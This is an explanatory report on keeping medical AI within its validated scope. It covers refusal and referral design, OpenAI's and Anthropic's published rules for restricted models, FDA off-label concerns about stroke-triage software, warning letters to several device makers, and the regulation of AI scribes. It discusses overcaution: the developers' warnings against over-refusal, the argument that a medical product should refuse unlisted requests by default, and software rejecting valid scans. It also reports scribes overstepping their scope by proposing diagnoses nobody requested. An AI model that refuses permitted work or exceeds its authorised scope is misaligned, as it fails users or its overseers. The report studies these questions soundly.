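When a product recognises an out-of-scope request, it should tell the user that it hasn't been validated for the task, where to go instead, and what to do in an emergency. For the question about stopping an antidepressant, the herb app might reply: "This app only reports known interactions between herbs and drugs. Nobody has tested it for choosing treatments. Please ask your pharmacist or the doctor who prescribed your antidepressant. If you feel in immediate danger, call 911."

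Telling a user that nobody has tested the model on their kind of request is more useful than saying "I can't help with that", because it gives them a reason not to keep rephrasing the question until the model answers. The model should say this before anything else. *Rethinking Patient Education as Multi-turn Multi-modal Interaction* (2026), which scores AI systems that explain medical reports to patients, penalises a system that answers part of an out-of-scope question before refusing. It doesn't require an explanation after the refusal. This keeps the scoring simple, but a patient who gets only a refusal doesn't know what to do next.

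The referral can also include practical help. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) describes a voice assistant for older adults that is scripted to decline to give medical advice and suggest a health professional. Where appropriate, it may also help the person describe how often a symptom occurs, how long it lasts and how it affects them. This prepares the person for an appointment without the assistant assessing the symptom. If the person mentions self-harm, the assistant is scripted to give a crisis line, or 911 if the danger is immediate.

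Deciding which users need the emergency line is a kind of triage, a medical task that somebody would have to validate. It is safer to put a fixed line in every flag about health, even though users who see it often will start to skip it. UpDoc's lock treats unlisted symptoms in much the same way.

Some valid requests will be wrongly flagged, like the 194 in the example, so the reply should also give the user a way to continue. The herb app could ask whether the user wants to know about a recorded interaction and, if so, run the ordinary lookup. It would then answer many of the valid requests without answering those outside its list.

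### Refusal or a flagged answer?

A product could instead answer the out-of-scope question and attach a warning. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test for AI agents that talk to patients, an agent is supposed to do something similar. It should present advice about a patient's medicines as education, with phrases like "your provider may recommend", and tell the patient to confirm it with a provider before acting.

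The argument for answering with a warning is that a patient who is refused still needs an answer, and may take the question to a general chatbot that has no record of their prescriptions, or give up. A mistaken warning also does much less harm than a mistaken refusal, because the 194 people with valid requests would still get their answers, with one unnecessary sentence added.

But the 285 people with out-of-scope requests would get answers that nobody had validated, and the warning would not make those answers more accurate. "Your provider may recommend stopping the herb" is only slightly weaker than "stop the herb", and a patient who can't reach the provider until Monday may treat them as the same. There is also a legal problem, because the maker would have deliberately designed its product to answer unlisted questions. US law treats design as evidence of intended use, and a disclaimer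 did not protect the sellers of "incense" that people smoked.

When patients use an approved product alone, it therefore seems better for the product to refuse any request about their own diagnosis or treatment by default and give a good referral. Flagged answers are easier to defend when the question is about general facts, such as what a listed drug is for, or when the user is a clinician who can check the answer. The maker should still count how often each kind of flag appears, because repeated questions about the same unlisted task are a reason to validate it.

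### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of a restricted model

A maker who relies on written instructions also relies on how the developer trained the model to treat them. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules on this.

OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* presented the first version of the rules for its models in 2024. If a user's instructions conflict with those of the developer (here, the company that builds the product), the developer's take precedence. In OpenAI's example, a developer sets up a maths tutor that gives hints rather than solutions, so a student who demands the answer should still get only a hint. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) tells the model to obey developers and users unless an instruction falls into certain categories that call for refusal or a limited, safe answer. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the company would be judging moral questions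 on a very broad scale if the model chose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society.

Precedence settles conflicts, but an out-of-scope request often doesn't conflict with any instruction. For example, a patient's question about a painkiller doesn't conflict with an instruction to help with insulin unless the maker has also told the model to refuse everything else.

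*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. When the instructions from the operator, Anthropic's word for the company building the product, neither cover nor exclude a task, Claude should generally help, within the spirit of those instructions. For example, a customer-service assistant for one software product can typically answer a general coding question.

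This default suits most businesses but not regulated products, whose makers have no approval to offer unlisted tasks. Operators can override it. The constitution lets them restrict Claude to their core use, and Claude should follow a restriction that plausibly has a legitimate business reason, even an unstated one. For example, an airline can forbid its assistant to discuss the weather, presumably so that customers don't take its remarks as a forecast of delays. The maker of a medical product should therefore write a closed list of tasks, with an instruction to refuse everything else, rather than a description of the product's role.

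The constitution also gives users protections that an operator cannot switch off. Claude should always be willing to tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere, and should always refer them to emergency services or give basic safety information when someone's life is at risk. A good flag would contain much the same information, although the constitution doesn't require Claude to give a reason for declining.

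Both companies also discourage over-refusal. One of OpenAI's 2024 examples gives "I can't help with that" as the wrong reply to a shopkeeper who asks about common shoplifting methods. Askell and colleagues write that unhelpfulness is never "trivially 'safe'", and they count overly cautious, poor answers to medical questions as failures. Discouraging over-refusal is reasonable for a general assistant, but it could make a model more likely to answer requests just outside its list, which the maker of a medical product wants it to refuse.

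Neither set of rules guarantees what a model will do. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to the constitution, and it expects to revise the document. A device maker therefore has to test its closed list on the exact model version it sells, and repeat the test when the developer changes the model.

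## Stroke-scan software: off-label use by clinicians

Users can rely on a product for tasks outside its list even when the product itself performs only the listed tasks. This seems to have happened with software that looks for blocked brain arteries in stroke patients. Like Aidoc's triage software, it cannot receive an out-of-scope request, but in 2022 the FDA warned that clinicians might be relying on it to diagnose blockages, a use the agency had never approved.

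### What the FDA allowed in 2018

A large vessel occlusion, a blockage in one of the brain's large arteries, is a common cause of stroke. Doctors can sometimes remove or dissolve the clot, but brain tissue dies while the patient waits. In February 2018 the FDA authorised Viz.ai's ContaCT software to alert specialists to suspected blockages. ContaCT had no predicate, so it went through De Novo classification, which let later triage software use the 510(k) route.

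The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *ContaCT*, describes a single-purpose algorithm. When a patient with a suspected stroke has a CT angiogram (a scan with contrast dye that shows the arteries), the hospital's system automatically sends ContaCT a copy. The algorithm traces the large arteries and measures the length filled with dye. If that length is below a fixed threshold of 60 mm, the software notifies a neurovascular specialist. The specialist can preview a compressed image on a phone but must view the full images on a diagnostic viewer before deciding on care. A radiologist still reads the scan as usual.

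Viz.ai tested ContaCT on 300 stored scans from two US sites, about half of them with a blockage. Sensitivity was 87.8% and specificity was 89.6%. For 44 of the correctly flagged scans, the radiology report recorded when the radiologist had notified a specialist. In those cases, the radiologist took an average of 59 minutes to notify a specialist, and ContaCT took 7 minutes.

### Why a missing flag does not rule out a blockage

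ContaCT missed about one blockage in eight. The FDA accepted this because a radiologist would still read every scan, so a patient whose blockage the software missed would be no worse off than without it. That reasoning fails if someone treats an unflagged scan as normal.

Suppose 1,000 patients with suspected strokes are scanned, and 100 of them have a blockage. At the study's error rates, the software flags 88 of the blockages and misses 12. It also flags 94 of the 900 patients without one. Slightly under half of its flags are right, which is enough to help decide whose scan to open first but far too low to confirm a diagnosis. An unflagged scan has only a 1.5% chance of showing a blockage, but if the hospital treated every unflagged scan as clear, 12 of the 100 patients who needed urgent treatment might not get it in time.

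The blockage could also be in an artery that the software doesn't check. Viz.ai later renamed the product Viz LVO. Its October 2022 clearance, listed by Innolitics, names only the end of the internal carotid artery and the first segment of the middle cerebral artery. It doesn't include the basilar artery, at the back of the brain, where a clot can also be deadly.

The FDA had foreseen these problems. Its 2018 summary lists the risks that clinicians would use the alerts for diagnosis, run the software on the wrong patients, or run it on scans from incompatible equipment. The agency relied on testing and labelling to control these risks.

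### The FDA's letter of April 2022

The FDA issued the warning in a letter to health care providers, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022). The letter applied to all triage software for these blockages and named no product. The FDA wrote that "information from real-world use" suggested providers might not know what the software was for. It did not describe that information, or report how many hospitals were involved or whether any patient was harmed.

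The letter warned against relying on the software for diagnosis and against using it on arteries its maker had not designed it to check. Either could lead to a late or missed diagnosis, and the patient could be injured or die. Vivek Bansal, a doctor quoted in Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Issues Advisory on Use of AI and Machine Learning*, suggested that any over-reliance might come from teams trying to do the right thing under tight time constraints. The product's design may add to the temptation to rely on it, because the specialist receives an alert and an image long before the radiologist calls.

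The FDA asked providers to have an imaging physician interpret every scan, whether or not the software flags it. It also asked them to learn which arteries their software covers, by reading the label or contacting the maker, and encouraged them to report any harm.

The agency said only that it was working with the makers to keep providers informed. It did not recall any product, order a label change or forbid any use. McCarty (2022) pointed out in *FDA advises on intended use of software used for patients* that clinicians were still free to use the software outside its label.

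In July 2023 the FDA added a reference to Kunst and colleagues' *Real-World Performance of Large Vessel Occlusion Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The researchers had run two of these products on consecutive stroke scans at two hospitals and compared the results with the makers' figures. The FDA had funded the study, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA issues reminder on use of CADt devices*, but did not change its recommendations.

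### Why clinicians may go off-label and makers may not promote it

Federal law largely explains the FDA's restraint. Section 396 of title 21 (U.S. Code, *Practice of medicine*, 2024) protects a practitioner's freedom to use any lawfully sold device on a patient "for any condition or disease", provided the two have a legitimate professional relationship. The section's last sentence, given in OpenJurist's *21 USC 396*, preserves the existing ban on promoting unapproved uses. A neurologist may therefore use ContaCT off-label, but Viz.ai may not market it for that use.

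Cortez, in *The Statutory Case against Off-Label Promotion*, traces this to a long-standing division of authority. The FDA regulates manufacturers and the claims they make, but it has no jurisdiction over the practice of medicine. States license doctors and can discipline them, and patients can sue.

*FDA Medical Communications and Intended Use* (Klasmeier, 2023) notes that off-label use of devices is common. Much of it is deliberate. The Society of Interventional Radiology's 2007 position, quoted in *Malpractice in Radiology*, supports off-label use based on sound scientific evidence or sound medical opinion. A doctor who meets that standard has thought about the patient and the gap in the evidence, whereas the stroke letter concerned clinicians who might not have realised there was a gap.

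### When no clinician makes the choice

ContaCT receives scans automatically, whereas a doctor must decide to insert a stent. In practice, whoever sets up the hospital's image routing decides which patients ContaCT analyses. Its label covers only patients over 22, but it may process a 15-year-old's CT angiogram for a suspected stroke without any clinician having chosen to use it off-label. The FDA summary describes automatic filters for incomplete scans, poor image quality and "inappropriate physiology", but none for age.

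A maker can build such a limit into the product, but automatic limits can cause over-refusal in scan software too. In *Subtalar Arthroereisis with Calcaneus Stop Screws*, a study of foot X-rays, the program BoneMetrics did not process 85 of 659 images because the patients were under ten. It also rejected 131 images because it misidentified the body part, although people could measure those images by hand.

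Section 396 protects a practitioner treating a patient, so it fits software that acts alone even less well. If a patient uses an app at home, or an AI system sends a prescription to a pharmacy before any doctor sees it, there may be no practitioner's judgement to protect. The section neither forbids nor protects such uses. Software that goes beyond its list without anyone deciding that it should looks more like a fault in the maker's design than a doctor's off-label choice.

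Davis (2024), in *Regulating the Off-Label Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, argues that even a doctor's presence may be a weak safeguard, because doctors seldom have expertise in AI and often can't find out why a model produced a result. Davis wants binding federal rules in place of the FDA's non-binding guidance, with state regulation to fill the gaps. A federal ban on doctors' off-label use would conflict with section 396. But the section preserves the FDA's power to restrict a device's sale, distribution or labelling as part of its clearance, so the agency could tighten the conditions on autonomous products without a new statute.

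### How common is it?

No study seems to have measured how often clinicians use AI devices off-label. The closest figure comes from a survey described in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025). The survey ran from May to August 2022 and had 491 respondents, including hospital leaders, radiologists and IT staff. Among hospitals with FDA-cleared imaging AI, 62% used it only in patients aged 22 or over, while 24% used it in younger patients as well.

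The FDA has cleared some tools for children, so the 24% is not an off-label rate. It is also a share of hospitals rather than scans, so a hospital that analysed one child's scan counts as much as one that does so daily.

The American College of Radiology's *Supporting Your Practice with AI Resources for Pediatric Radiology* (2022) warned that no triage tool then on the market was intended for children, and that most children have their scans outside dedicated children's hospitals. Any hospital that ran triage software on a child's scan at the time was therefore using it off-label. Of the hospitals in the Pew survey that used cleared tools, nearly half used them to prioritise scans, but the published results do not show how many did so for children. The college apparently didn't know either, since its *AI Was Not Designed for Pediatric Patients* asked members which tools they were using on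 children.

Few tools are labelled for children. AuntMinnie's *Physicians prod U.S. FDA for pediatric AI regulatory carveout* reports that 18 of 723 radiology devices were. A device labelled for children may not have been validated on them. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* (Laborie, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 149 AI devices of all kinds that were labelled for children. Only 28 were known to have included children in their validation data, 22 had used only adults, and there was no information on the other 99.

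Off-label use on scans taken with unvalidated equipment or settings is even harder to count. Viz.ai's study, for example, excluded scans with slices thicker than 0.625 mm, but there seem to be no figures on how many hospitals run such software on thicker ones. These settings can affect what the software detects. In *Inconsistency of AI in intracranial aneurysm detection with varying dose*, researchers scanned a test object containing aneurysms (bulges in an artery) 126 times, varying the radiation dose and how the computer built the image. The AI gave a negative result 9 times, though the aneurysms did not change.

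Researchers know much more about off-label use of drugs than of stroke-scan software. According to the patient-safety organisation ECRI, one study found that nearly 80% of children discharged from pediatric hospitals had received at least one off-label drug, and another found that 36% of medication orders in an intensive care unit were off-label. Researchers can compare a prescription with the drug's label, but a radiology report may not record that software analysed the scan.

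### What reports and records can reveal

Device makers and hospitals must report certain harms to the FDA, and these reports should include harms caused by user error. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 such reports from 2010 to 2023, linked to a set of 823 AI devices. Fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports. None of the reports gave the location of the event, and 73% did not show whether the person reporting it was a health professional.

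Only two of the 943 reports concerned devices with ContaCT's product code. Harm from these products may be rare, but the reports are weak evidence of that. If a doctor sends a patient home after the software does not flag a scan, the hospital may record a missed stroke and never connect it to the software.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, combined the US reports with safety notices from 18 European countries. Of 903 AI devices, 31 had a reported problem with how people used them, and 12 of those 31 (39%) were later recalled, compared with 3.6% of the other devices. After adjustment for other factors, usage problems were associated with about three times the risk of recall, though plausible values ranged from no increase to more than tenfold. Usage problems include ordinary mistakes as well as off-label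 use, so the data can't be used to calculate a separate rate for either.

Hospital records could reveal some off-label use. Scan files usually contain the patient's age, the scanner model and the slice thickness, which a hospital could compare with the software's label to count mismatches. It is harder to detect when a clinician relies on the absence of a flag, because that is part of the clinician's private reasoning. The best available clue might be timing, such as a decision to discharge a patient before the radiologist had read the scan. A hospital would have to look for these cases, and in the Pew survey 23% of respondents using cleared tools did no monitoring.

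### The case for and against

The main argument for off-label use is that some patients would otherwise have no tool. Whitney and colleagues, writing on the ethics of imaging AI, argue that a complete ban could forfeit real benefits. They propose that developers, hospitals, clinicians and patients or their representatives share responsibility.

Some software approved for adults works fairly well in children. *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence approved for adults* reports that a chest X-ray program was up to 96.9% accurate in patients aged 18 or under. But that figure excludes children aged two or younger and all findings of an enlarged heart, so a hospital could not assume the same accuracy for every child.

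Other results are much worse. Laborie and colleagues reviewed 20 studies of adult-trained imaging AI applied to children without adaptation, and all but two reported a drop in performance. For lung nodules, sensitivity fell from 68–100% in adults to 26–68% in children. Children aged two or younger generally had the worst results. The direction of the change is fairly consistent, but its size is uncertain because many of the studies used small or highly selected groups and some tested the same children.

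Triage software can harm a child even though a radiologist reads the scan anyway. When the software moves other patients up the queue, a child it hasn't flagged waits longer than before. If the software is bad at recognising children's illnesses, it systematically delays the reading of the sickest children's scans. The American College of Radiology raised this concern about adult triage tools in 2022.

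A reasonable compromise is to allow off-label use when a clinician has chosen it, the hospital has tested the software on its own patients from the off-label group, and nobody treats a negative result as reassurance. *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* shows what such a test can look like. The researchers ran an adult tool on 958 stored X-rays of children aged 2 to 14, separated the younger children from the older ones, and tried new thresholds alongside the vendor's. Many hospitals skip even a basic check. In the Pew survey, only 26% of respondents with cleared tools had tested all of them on images from their own patients.

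### Who is liable

The clinician is usually the first target of a lawsuit. According to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, most legal experts hold the professional responsible for the final decision when AI only assists. Off-label use is not negligent in itself. A court would ask, normally with the help of an expert witness, whether a competent doctor could have justified it. A doctor who discharged a stroke patient because the software raised no flag would have a weak defence, since both the label and the FDA's letter warn against relying on the software for diagnosis.

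Patients may also claim that they never gave informed consent. Davis quotes a 2021 article by Syed and colleagues that found no appellate court had required doctors to tell patients a use was off-label, though disclosure may still protect doctors.

*Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare* explains that hospitals can themselves face claims for corporate negligence. Such claims seem especially apt when software analyses scans automatically, because the hospital bought the software and decided which scans it would receive.

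The maker can be liable for failing to warn. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), which Davis discusses, a surgeon used a surgical robot on an obese patient although the manual advised against it, and the patient suffered serious complications. Washington State's supreme court held that the manufacturer had a duty to warn the hospital as well as the surgeon. The ruling binds only courts in that state, and the judges did not describe the operation as off-label. If other courts apply it to software, a warning that reaches only the radiologist may not be enough, because the hospital's IT staff may decide whose scans the software reads.

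## Enforcement against software sold for uses it was not approved for

Doctors may use a device off-label, but when the FDA believes the maker has sold it for such a use, the agency may publish a warning letter. In the letter, the agency lists the alleged violations, gives the company 15 business days to reply with a plan, and threatens further action such as seizure, a court injunction or fines. The letter does not by itself take the product off the market.

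Three recent letters show how the FDA builds such a case. iRhythm allegedly went beyond its clearance, Exer Labs relied on an exemption from review, and WHOOP denied that its product was a medical device.

### iRhythm: a heart monitor sold for higher-risk patients

iRhythm's Zio AT is a patch that records the heart's electrical activity for up to 14 days and sends possible rhythm problems to a monitoring centre. The FDA cleared it in 2017, according to MassDevice, for long-term monitoring of adults who are not in critical care. In FDA's *iRhythm Technologies, Inc* (2023), a warning letter dated 25 May, the agency explained that the clearance was for patients who do not need real-time monitoring, because the patch's reports could come too late for a life-threatening arrhythmia (abnormal heart rhythm).

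iRhythm's website and other documents described the patch as a "mobile cardiac telemetry monitor" for "near real-time monitoring" of "high-risk patients", and promised that it could send notifications "immediately". None of these phrases names a new disease. The FDA objected because they describe a new group of patients, who could die if a warning came late.

The company offered to delete "high-risk" and to replace "near real-time monitoring" with "near real time cardiac event monitoring". The FDA rejected this because the new phrase still implied use in patients who need a quick warning.

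The marketing mattered more because the patch could transmit only 100 events triggered by the patient and 500 detected automatically before it stopped sending data. A patient averaging more than about 36 automatically detected events a day would reach the limit before the end of the 14 days. At 100 a day, the patient would reach it after five days and go the remaining nine without transmissions. The patients in the advertisements were presumably among the most likely to reach the limit.

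iRhythm did not disclose the limit to doctors in the labelling. The company called it a design limitation rather than a defect, and said it notified clinicians as a patient approached the limit so that they could replace the patch. The FDA replied that doctors needed to know about the limit beforehand.

Customers had complained about lost transmissions since at least 2019. During a summer 2022 inspection, the FDA found that these complaints included two deaths, though the letter does not establish that a working transmission would have saved either patient. The agency also listed two reports of patients who died while wearing the patch. iRhythm had learned of both in October 2021 and should have reported them within 30 days, but the FDA received the reports 11 and 13 months later, after the inspection. iRhythm then reviewed 999,328 complaints and found 13 more events to report, but the FDA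 thought the company had still missed two.

The FDA sent its letter about six years after the clearance and nine months after the inspection. The agency also objected to device changes it had not reviewed, including a 2019 algorithm adjustment that could affect which arrhythmias the patch detected.

iRhythm kept selling the patch while it applied for the missing clearances. The FDA granted the first in 2024, for earlier design changes, as MedTech Dive reported. A second followed a week later and covered further design changes and new labelling. MedTech Dive also reported that iRhythm had expanded its regulatory and quality staff from 20 people to more than 100 in two years, and had postponed its application for the next model. The letter therefore had a real cost, even though sales continued to grow.

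### Exer Labs: software that outgrew an exemption

Exer Labs, a Denver company, makes Exer Scan, which uses a phone or tablet and computer vision to assess how people move. The company listed the product with the FDA as "measuring exercise equipment". Devices in this category support exercise rehabilitation and take measurements such as a joint's range of motion. They need no 510(k) clearance if they stay within that purpose.

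The FDA decided from the company's website that Exer Scan no longer qualified for its exemption. FDA's *Exer Labs, Inc* (2025), dated 10 February, quotes the slogan "Use Clinical AI to Diagnose and Treat MSK Disorders" (MSK means musculoskeletal). Another passage offered to screen and treat patients with Parkinson's disease, tuberculosis and cerebral palsy. The FDA held that analysing a patient's data to find a particular disease is a new intended use, which the exemption does not cover.

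Software that reports how far a patient's knee bends in a video of them walking is measuring exercise. If it also reports that the patient's stiff gait suggests Parkinson's disease, it is making a diagnostic claim, and a wrong answer could harm a user even if the knee angle was exact.

An inspection of Exer in October 2024 found no procedures for controlling the design, handling complaints or training staff. Exer replied in November with new procedures and plans for a quality system, but the letter records no defence of the marketing. The FDA wrote less than four months after the inspection, but the letter gives no launch date, so it is unclear how long after launch the FDA wrote.

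Exer Scan was still listed as exempt after the letter, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI Health Law & Policy*. Companies enter these listings themselves, and a listing does not mean that the FDA agrees with it. The agency does not seem to have published a close-out letter, which would show that it considered the matter resolved.

Another company made nearly the same mistake within months. In *SeniorLife Technologies, Inc* (2025), the FDA again found that an AI product had gone beyond the exercise-equipment category. According to the law firm Covington's *Quarterly Medical Device Warning Letters Update* (2025), SeniorLife had marketed its app to screen for and "pre-diagnose" conditions including Alzheimer's disease. An exemption is attractive for this kind of software because nobody reviews the product before sale, but this also means the FDA doesn't check whether the product stays within the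 exempt category until a problem comes to light.

### WHOOP: blood pressure as wellness

WHOOP, which sells a fitness band, launched Blood Pressure Insights in May 2025. The feature estimates blood pressure daily from heart rate and blood flow during sleep, after users calibrate it with an ordinary cuff. WHOOP had no FDA clearance for the feature and argued that it needed none because the legal exclusion for healthy-lifestyle software applied. The FDA Group's *FDA Warning Letter Breakdown* quotes a disclaimer from the company's blog that the feature "is not a medical device and cannot diagnose or manage medical conditions".

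The FDA disagreed at two meetings that month and sent a warning letter on 14 July, 67 days after the launch article of 8 May. The law firm Mintz considered this fast for an agency that had just lost staff (*FDA Warning Letter Reminds Industry that Wellness Claims Only Go So Far*, 2025).

In *WHOOP, Inc* (2025), the FDA quoted the company's promise of "medical-grade health & performance insights" and its statement that "higher blood pressure may be an indicator of poor sleep". It also cited the product's design, which included a gauge that used green, yellow and orange to indicate a target range. But its main argument was that a blood pressure estimate is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, whatever the maker claims. The FDA had already cleared other blood pressure monitors as devices, although their labels did not mention either diagnosis.

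The FDA added that disclaimers could not outweigh the design, and cited "evidence of individuals using BPI to monitor their hypertension". This is the only one of the three letters in which the FDA used customers' behaviour to establish what a product is for. Karow (2026), a consultant to device companies, objected in *WHOOP, There It Is* that the agency did not say how many people did this or how it knew. Karow also thought the "inherently associated" test was too broad, since doctors use weight to diagnose obesity and the test would therefore make bathroom scales medical devices.

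The comparison with scales is a good objection to the test on its own, but the FDA had also argued that the feature was not low-risk. High blood pressure often has no symptoms, so a person who gets a falsely low estimate may see no reason to seek treatment. An inaccurate bathroom scale is less likely to hide a serious illness.

WHOOP refused to disable the feature, as Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025) reported in August. In 2025, Aktiia obtained clearance for a blood pressure monitor and Apple obtained it for a hypertension notification.

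### How the January 2026 guidance changed the WHOOP case

FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), issued on 6 January, revised the agency's guidance on low-risk lifestyle products. Under the revision, a non-invasive wearable may show blood pressure without being regulated as a device if its purpose is strictly wellness. The FDA also revised its guidance on decision-support software that month.

The conditions, listed in Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026), mostly concern what the maker claims and what the user sees. The product may not refer to diseases or diagnostic thresholds, guide treatment, or be presented as medical grade or a substitute for a cleared device. If its numbers resemble those used in clinics, the maker must have validated them. Covington points out the awkward result that a company must validate such numbers but may not advertise their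 clinical accuracy.

A wellness product is allowed to tell a user that seeing a health professional could be helpful. It is not allowed to name a condition or call the reading abnormal, so it is unclear how the message could include a reason to go.

The FDA closed the case on 17 June 2026. Citing the new guidance and the company's changes, it wrote in *WHOOP, Inc* (2026) that it did not intend to enforce the device requirements against the modified feature. The FDA did not find that the feature falls outside the definition of a device, and its decision does not cover later modifications. WHOOP told MedTech Dive that it had adjusted the dial's boundaries so that users would not mistake them for clinical categories. According to Karow, it had also removed the "medical-grade" wording. The company described its changes as "purely visual" in Fierce Biotech's *FDA drops blood pressure device enforcement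 against Whoop*.

WHOOP kept the feature on sale throughout, and the matter ended after changes to the dial, the wording and the policy. The hazard the FDA described in 2025 was a wrong number. The requirement to validate clinical-looking values could address that hazard, but the close-out letter gives no accuracy figures, so an outsider cannot tell from it how well WHOOP's estimates performed.

The change matters for general-purpose models because the 2025 reasoning considered a product's output, even if its maker had made no claims about it. Applied to a chatbot, that reasoning might have covered any answer that amounts to a diagnosis. The 2026 policy again puts more weight on claims and presentation. It does not address AI directly, and Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) notes that questions remain about how it applies to generative products.

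### AI scribes and the added suggestion

An AI scribe records a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Many scribes use large language models, so the model that writes the note may also be able to suggest a diagnosis. A maker can add diagnostic suggestions with a new button or a changed prompt, which makes scribes a clear example of scope creep.

Suppose a patient reports a cough and weight loss, and the doctor orders a chest X-ray. A basic AI scribe transcribes the conversation. A more advanced one condenses it into a note, and after an update it also proposes a test for tuberculosis, which the doctor never mentioned. England and Australia differ on which of these functions makes a scribe a medical device.

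NHS England, which runs the health service in England, said in April 2025 guidance on scribes that plain transcription was unlikely to make a product a medical device, but that generative summarising probably would. The second scribe in the example would therefore probably be a device even before it suggested anything. The burden is modest if the product falls into class I, the lowest UK risk class, because makers of most such devices declare their own compliance and register with the regulator.

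In June 2025 NHS England warned health organisations that AI scribes that didn't meet its requirements were in wide use, putting patient safety and data protection at risk. It addressed the buyers because it does not regulate medical devices. Warning buyers can work faster than bringing a case against each maker, since a hospital can stop using a product without waiting for a legal finding, but it depends on hospitals knowing what their staff have installed.

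Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration, or TGA, puts the line later, at new clinical content. A scribe may record, transcribe, translate and summarise without being a device, provided it adds nothing clinical that the health professional did not state. It becomes a device if its maker intends it to suggest diagnoses, treatments or investigations. The TGA's guidance applies this to individual functions, some of which are paraphrased here:

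| Function | Not a device | Device |
|---|---|---|
| Referral letter | Passes on what the clinician said or documented | Adds suggested diagnoses or treatments |
| Reference information | Displays it without applying it to a patient | Applies it to one patient to suggest care |
| Chatbot | Helps the user find or manage information | Produces new clinical conclusions |
| Summary of a patient's record | Organises the record without judging clinical significance | Selects or interprets information to suggest a diagnosis or treatment |

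A scribe that only summarises can still be a medical device because of what its maker claims. In one of the TGA's examples, two scribes have identical functions, but one is a device because its maker advertises that it guides diagnosis and improves patient outcomes. In another, the maker promises only administrative help and adds a disclaimer, but the product is still a device because users can request "insights" that include diagnoses. The TGA does not accept a general disclaimer here, and it expects makers to prevent foreseeable misuse through design before relying on warnings.

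The last row of the table will be the hardest to apply. A language model that summarises a long record has to select what to leave out, but the TGA's example of an acceptable discharge summary assumes a product that does not determine what is relevant in the record. Probably few generative summarisers meet that description literally. The English approach avoids this problem by counting generative summaries as probable devices, but it also covers many products that do little more than save typing.

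In Australia, a maker that adds a therapeutic function to its software must stop supplying the software until it is on the national register, remove the function, or qualify for an exemption. The exemption covers software that only makes recommendations to health professionals, does not replace their judgement, does not analyse data from another medical device, and shows how it reached each recommendation. The maker of exempt software must still notify the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), and the software remains a regulated device.

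### From complaints to compliance action in Australia

The TGA raised the problem in a July 2025 report. newsGP's *TGA weighs in on AI discussions* reported that users had told the agency that AI scribes "frequently propose diagnosis or treatment options" beyond what the clinician had identified. Developers maintained that their products only summarised notes, as The Medical Republic's *AI scribes come under TGA scrutiny* also reported. The TGA concluded that some makers might be breaking the law.

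It is unclear how many products this concerns. Information Age's *TGA stepping up regulation of AI scribes in healthcare* reported later in 2025 that most scribes did not yet include such features, and that the TGA had received few complaints. Both accounts could be true if a few widely used products made most of the suggestions. newsGP's *Little oversight* reported that the agency's review started with the more widely used scribes.

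The TGA collected information from suppliers through an online form, TGA's *Digital Scribes*. A supplier whose product passes must still reassess every new feature and, if a feature is a medical device, apply for registration before supplying it. This is sensible for software that changes every few weeks, but the supplier makes the first judgement about its own update.

On 3 August 2026 Tracey Duffy, a division head at the TGA, announced that the review had "moved into compliance action" against companies whose scribes operated as medical devices without approval. According to The Medical Republic's *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns* (2026), the review had found scope creep, AI that influenced clinicians' decisions and weak monitoring of products in use. Duffy named no company and said that action could follow within 12 months. If it takes that long,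 it will come about two years after the report.

Duffy also said that Australia needed no new legislation and that the agency would consider easier approval for AI products only once better monitoring after sale was in place. The TGA has since published its current guidance and the outcomes of the review, both listed in its *New information on digital scribes*.

### How often marketing and clearance disagree

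The best-known count, now old, comes from a 2023 systematic review in *JAMA Network Open*. Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs compared the marketing of 119 devices with their FDA clearance summaries. They judged 96 consistent, 15 discrepant and 8 "contentious", meaning that the match was debatable, so about one device in five had at least a possible mismatch.

That figure may include faults other than off-label promotion, so it can't be used as a rate of it. For example, a maker might have advertised AI that the clearance summary did not mention, without selling the product for sicker patients than it was cleared for. The study also predates most medical products built on language models, and no later study seems to have repeated the comparison on a similar scale.

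Counts of warning letters cannot replace it. King & Spalding's *2025 Device Marketing Enforcement Letters*, a law firm's chart of the year's letters, records the kind of communication that the FDA cited in each. The chart helps show what the agency reads, but it omits products that the FDA never looked at.

### What enforcement based on claims can miss

Across the three cases, the FDA read websites, company documents, complaint files and descriptions of the design. It does not report running the software on test inputs in any of them. Relying on documents is a reasonable shortcut for conventional software. Few people buy software for a function that nobody advertises, so a maker who wants to profit from an unapproved use generally has to advertise it, which creates public evidence that is easy to obtain. Claims also influence how buyers use a product. Judging makers on their own statements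 also avoids making them liable for every customer who misuses a fitness band, which was one of Karow's concerns.

The shortcut is weaker for a general-purpose model, because users can discover an unlisted function just by asking for it. A scribe might have modest advertising and no "insights" button, but include a box where the doctor can request changes to the note. A doctor could type "what else could this be?" and get five diagnoses. Under the TGA's guidance, a chatbot function intended to produce new clinical conclusions is a device, but a regulator would need someone to type the question to find out that this scribe produces them, because the website would not show it.

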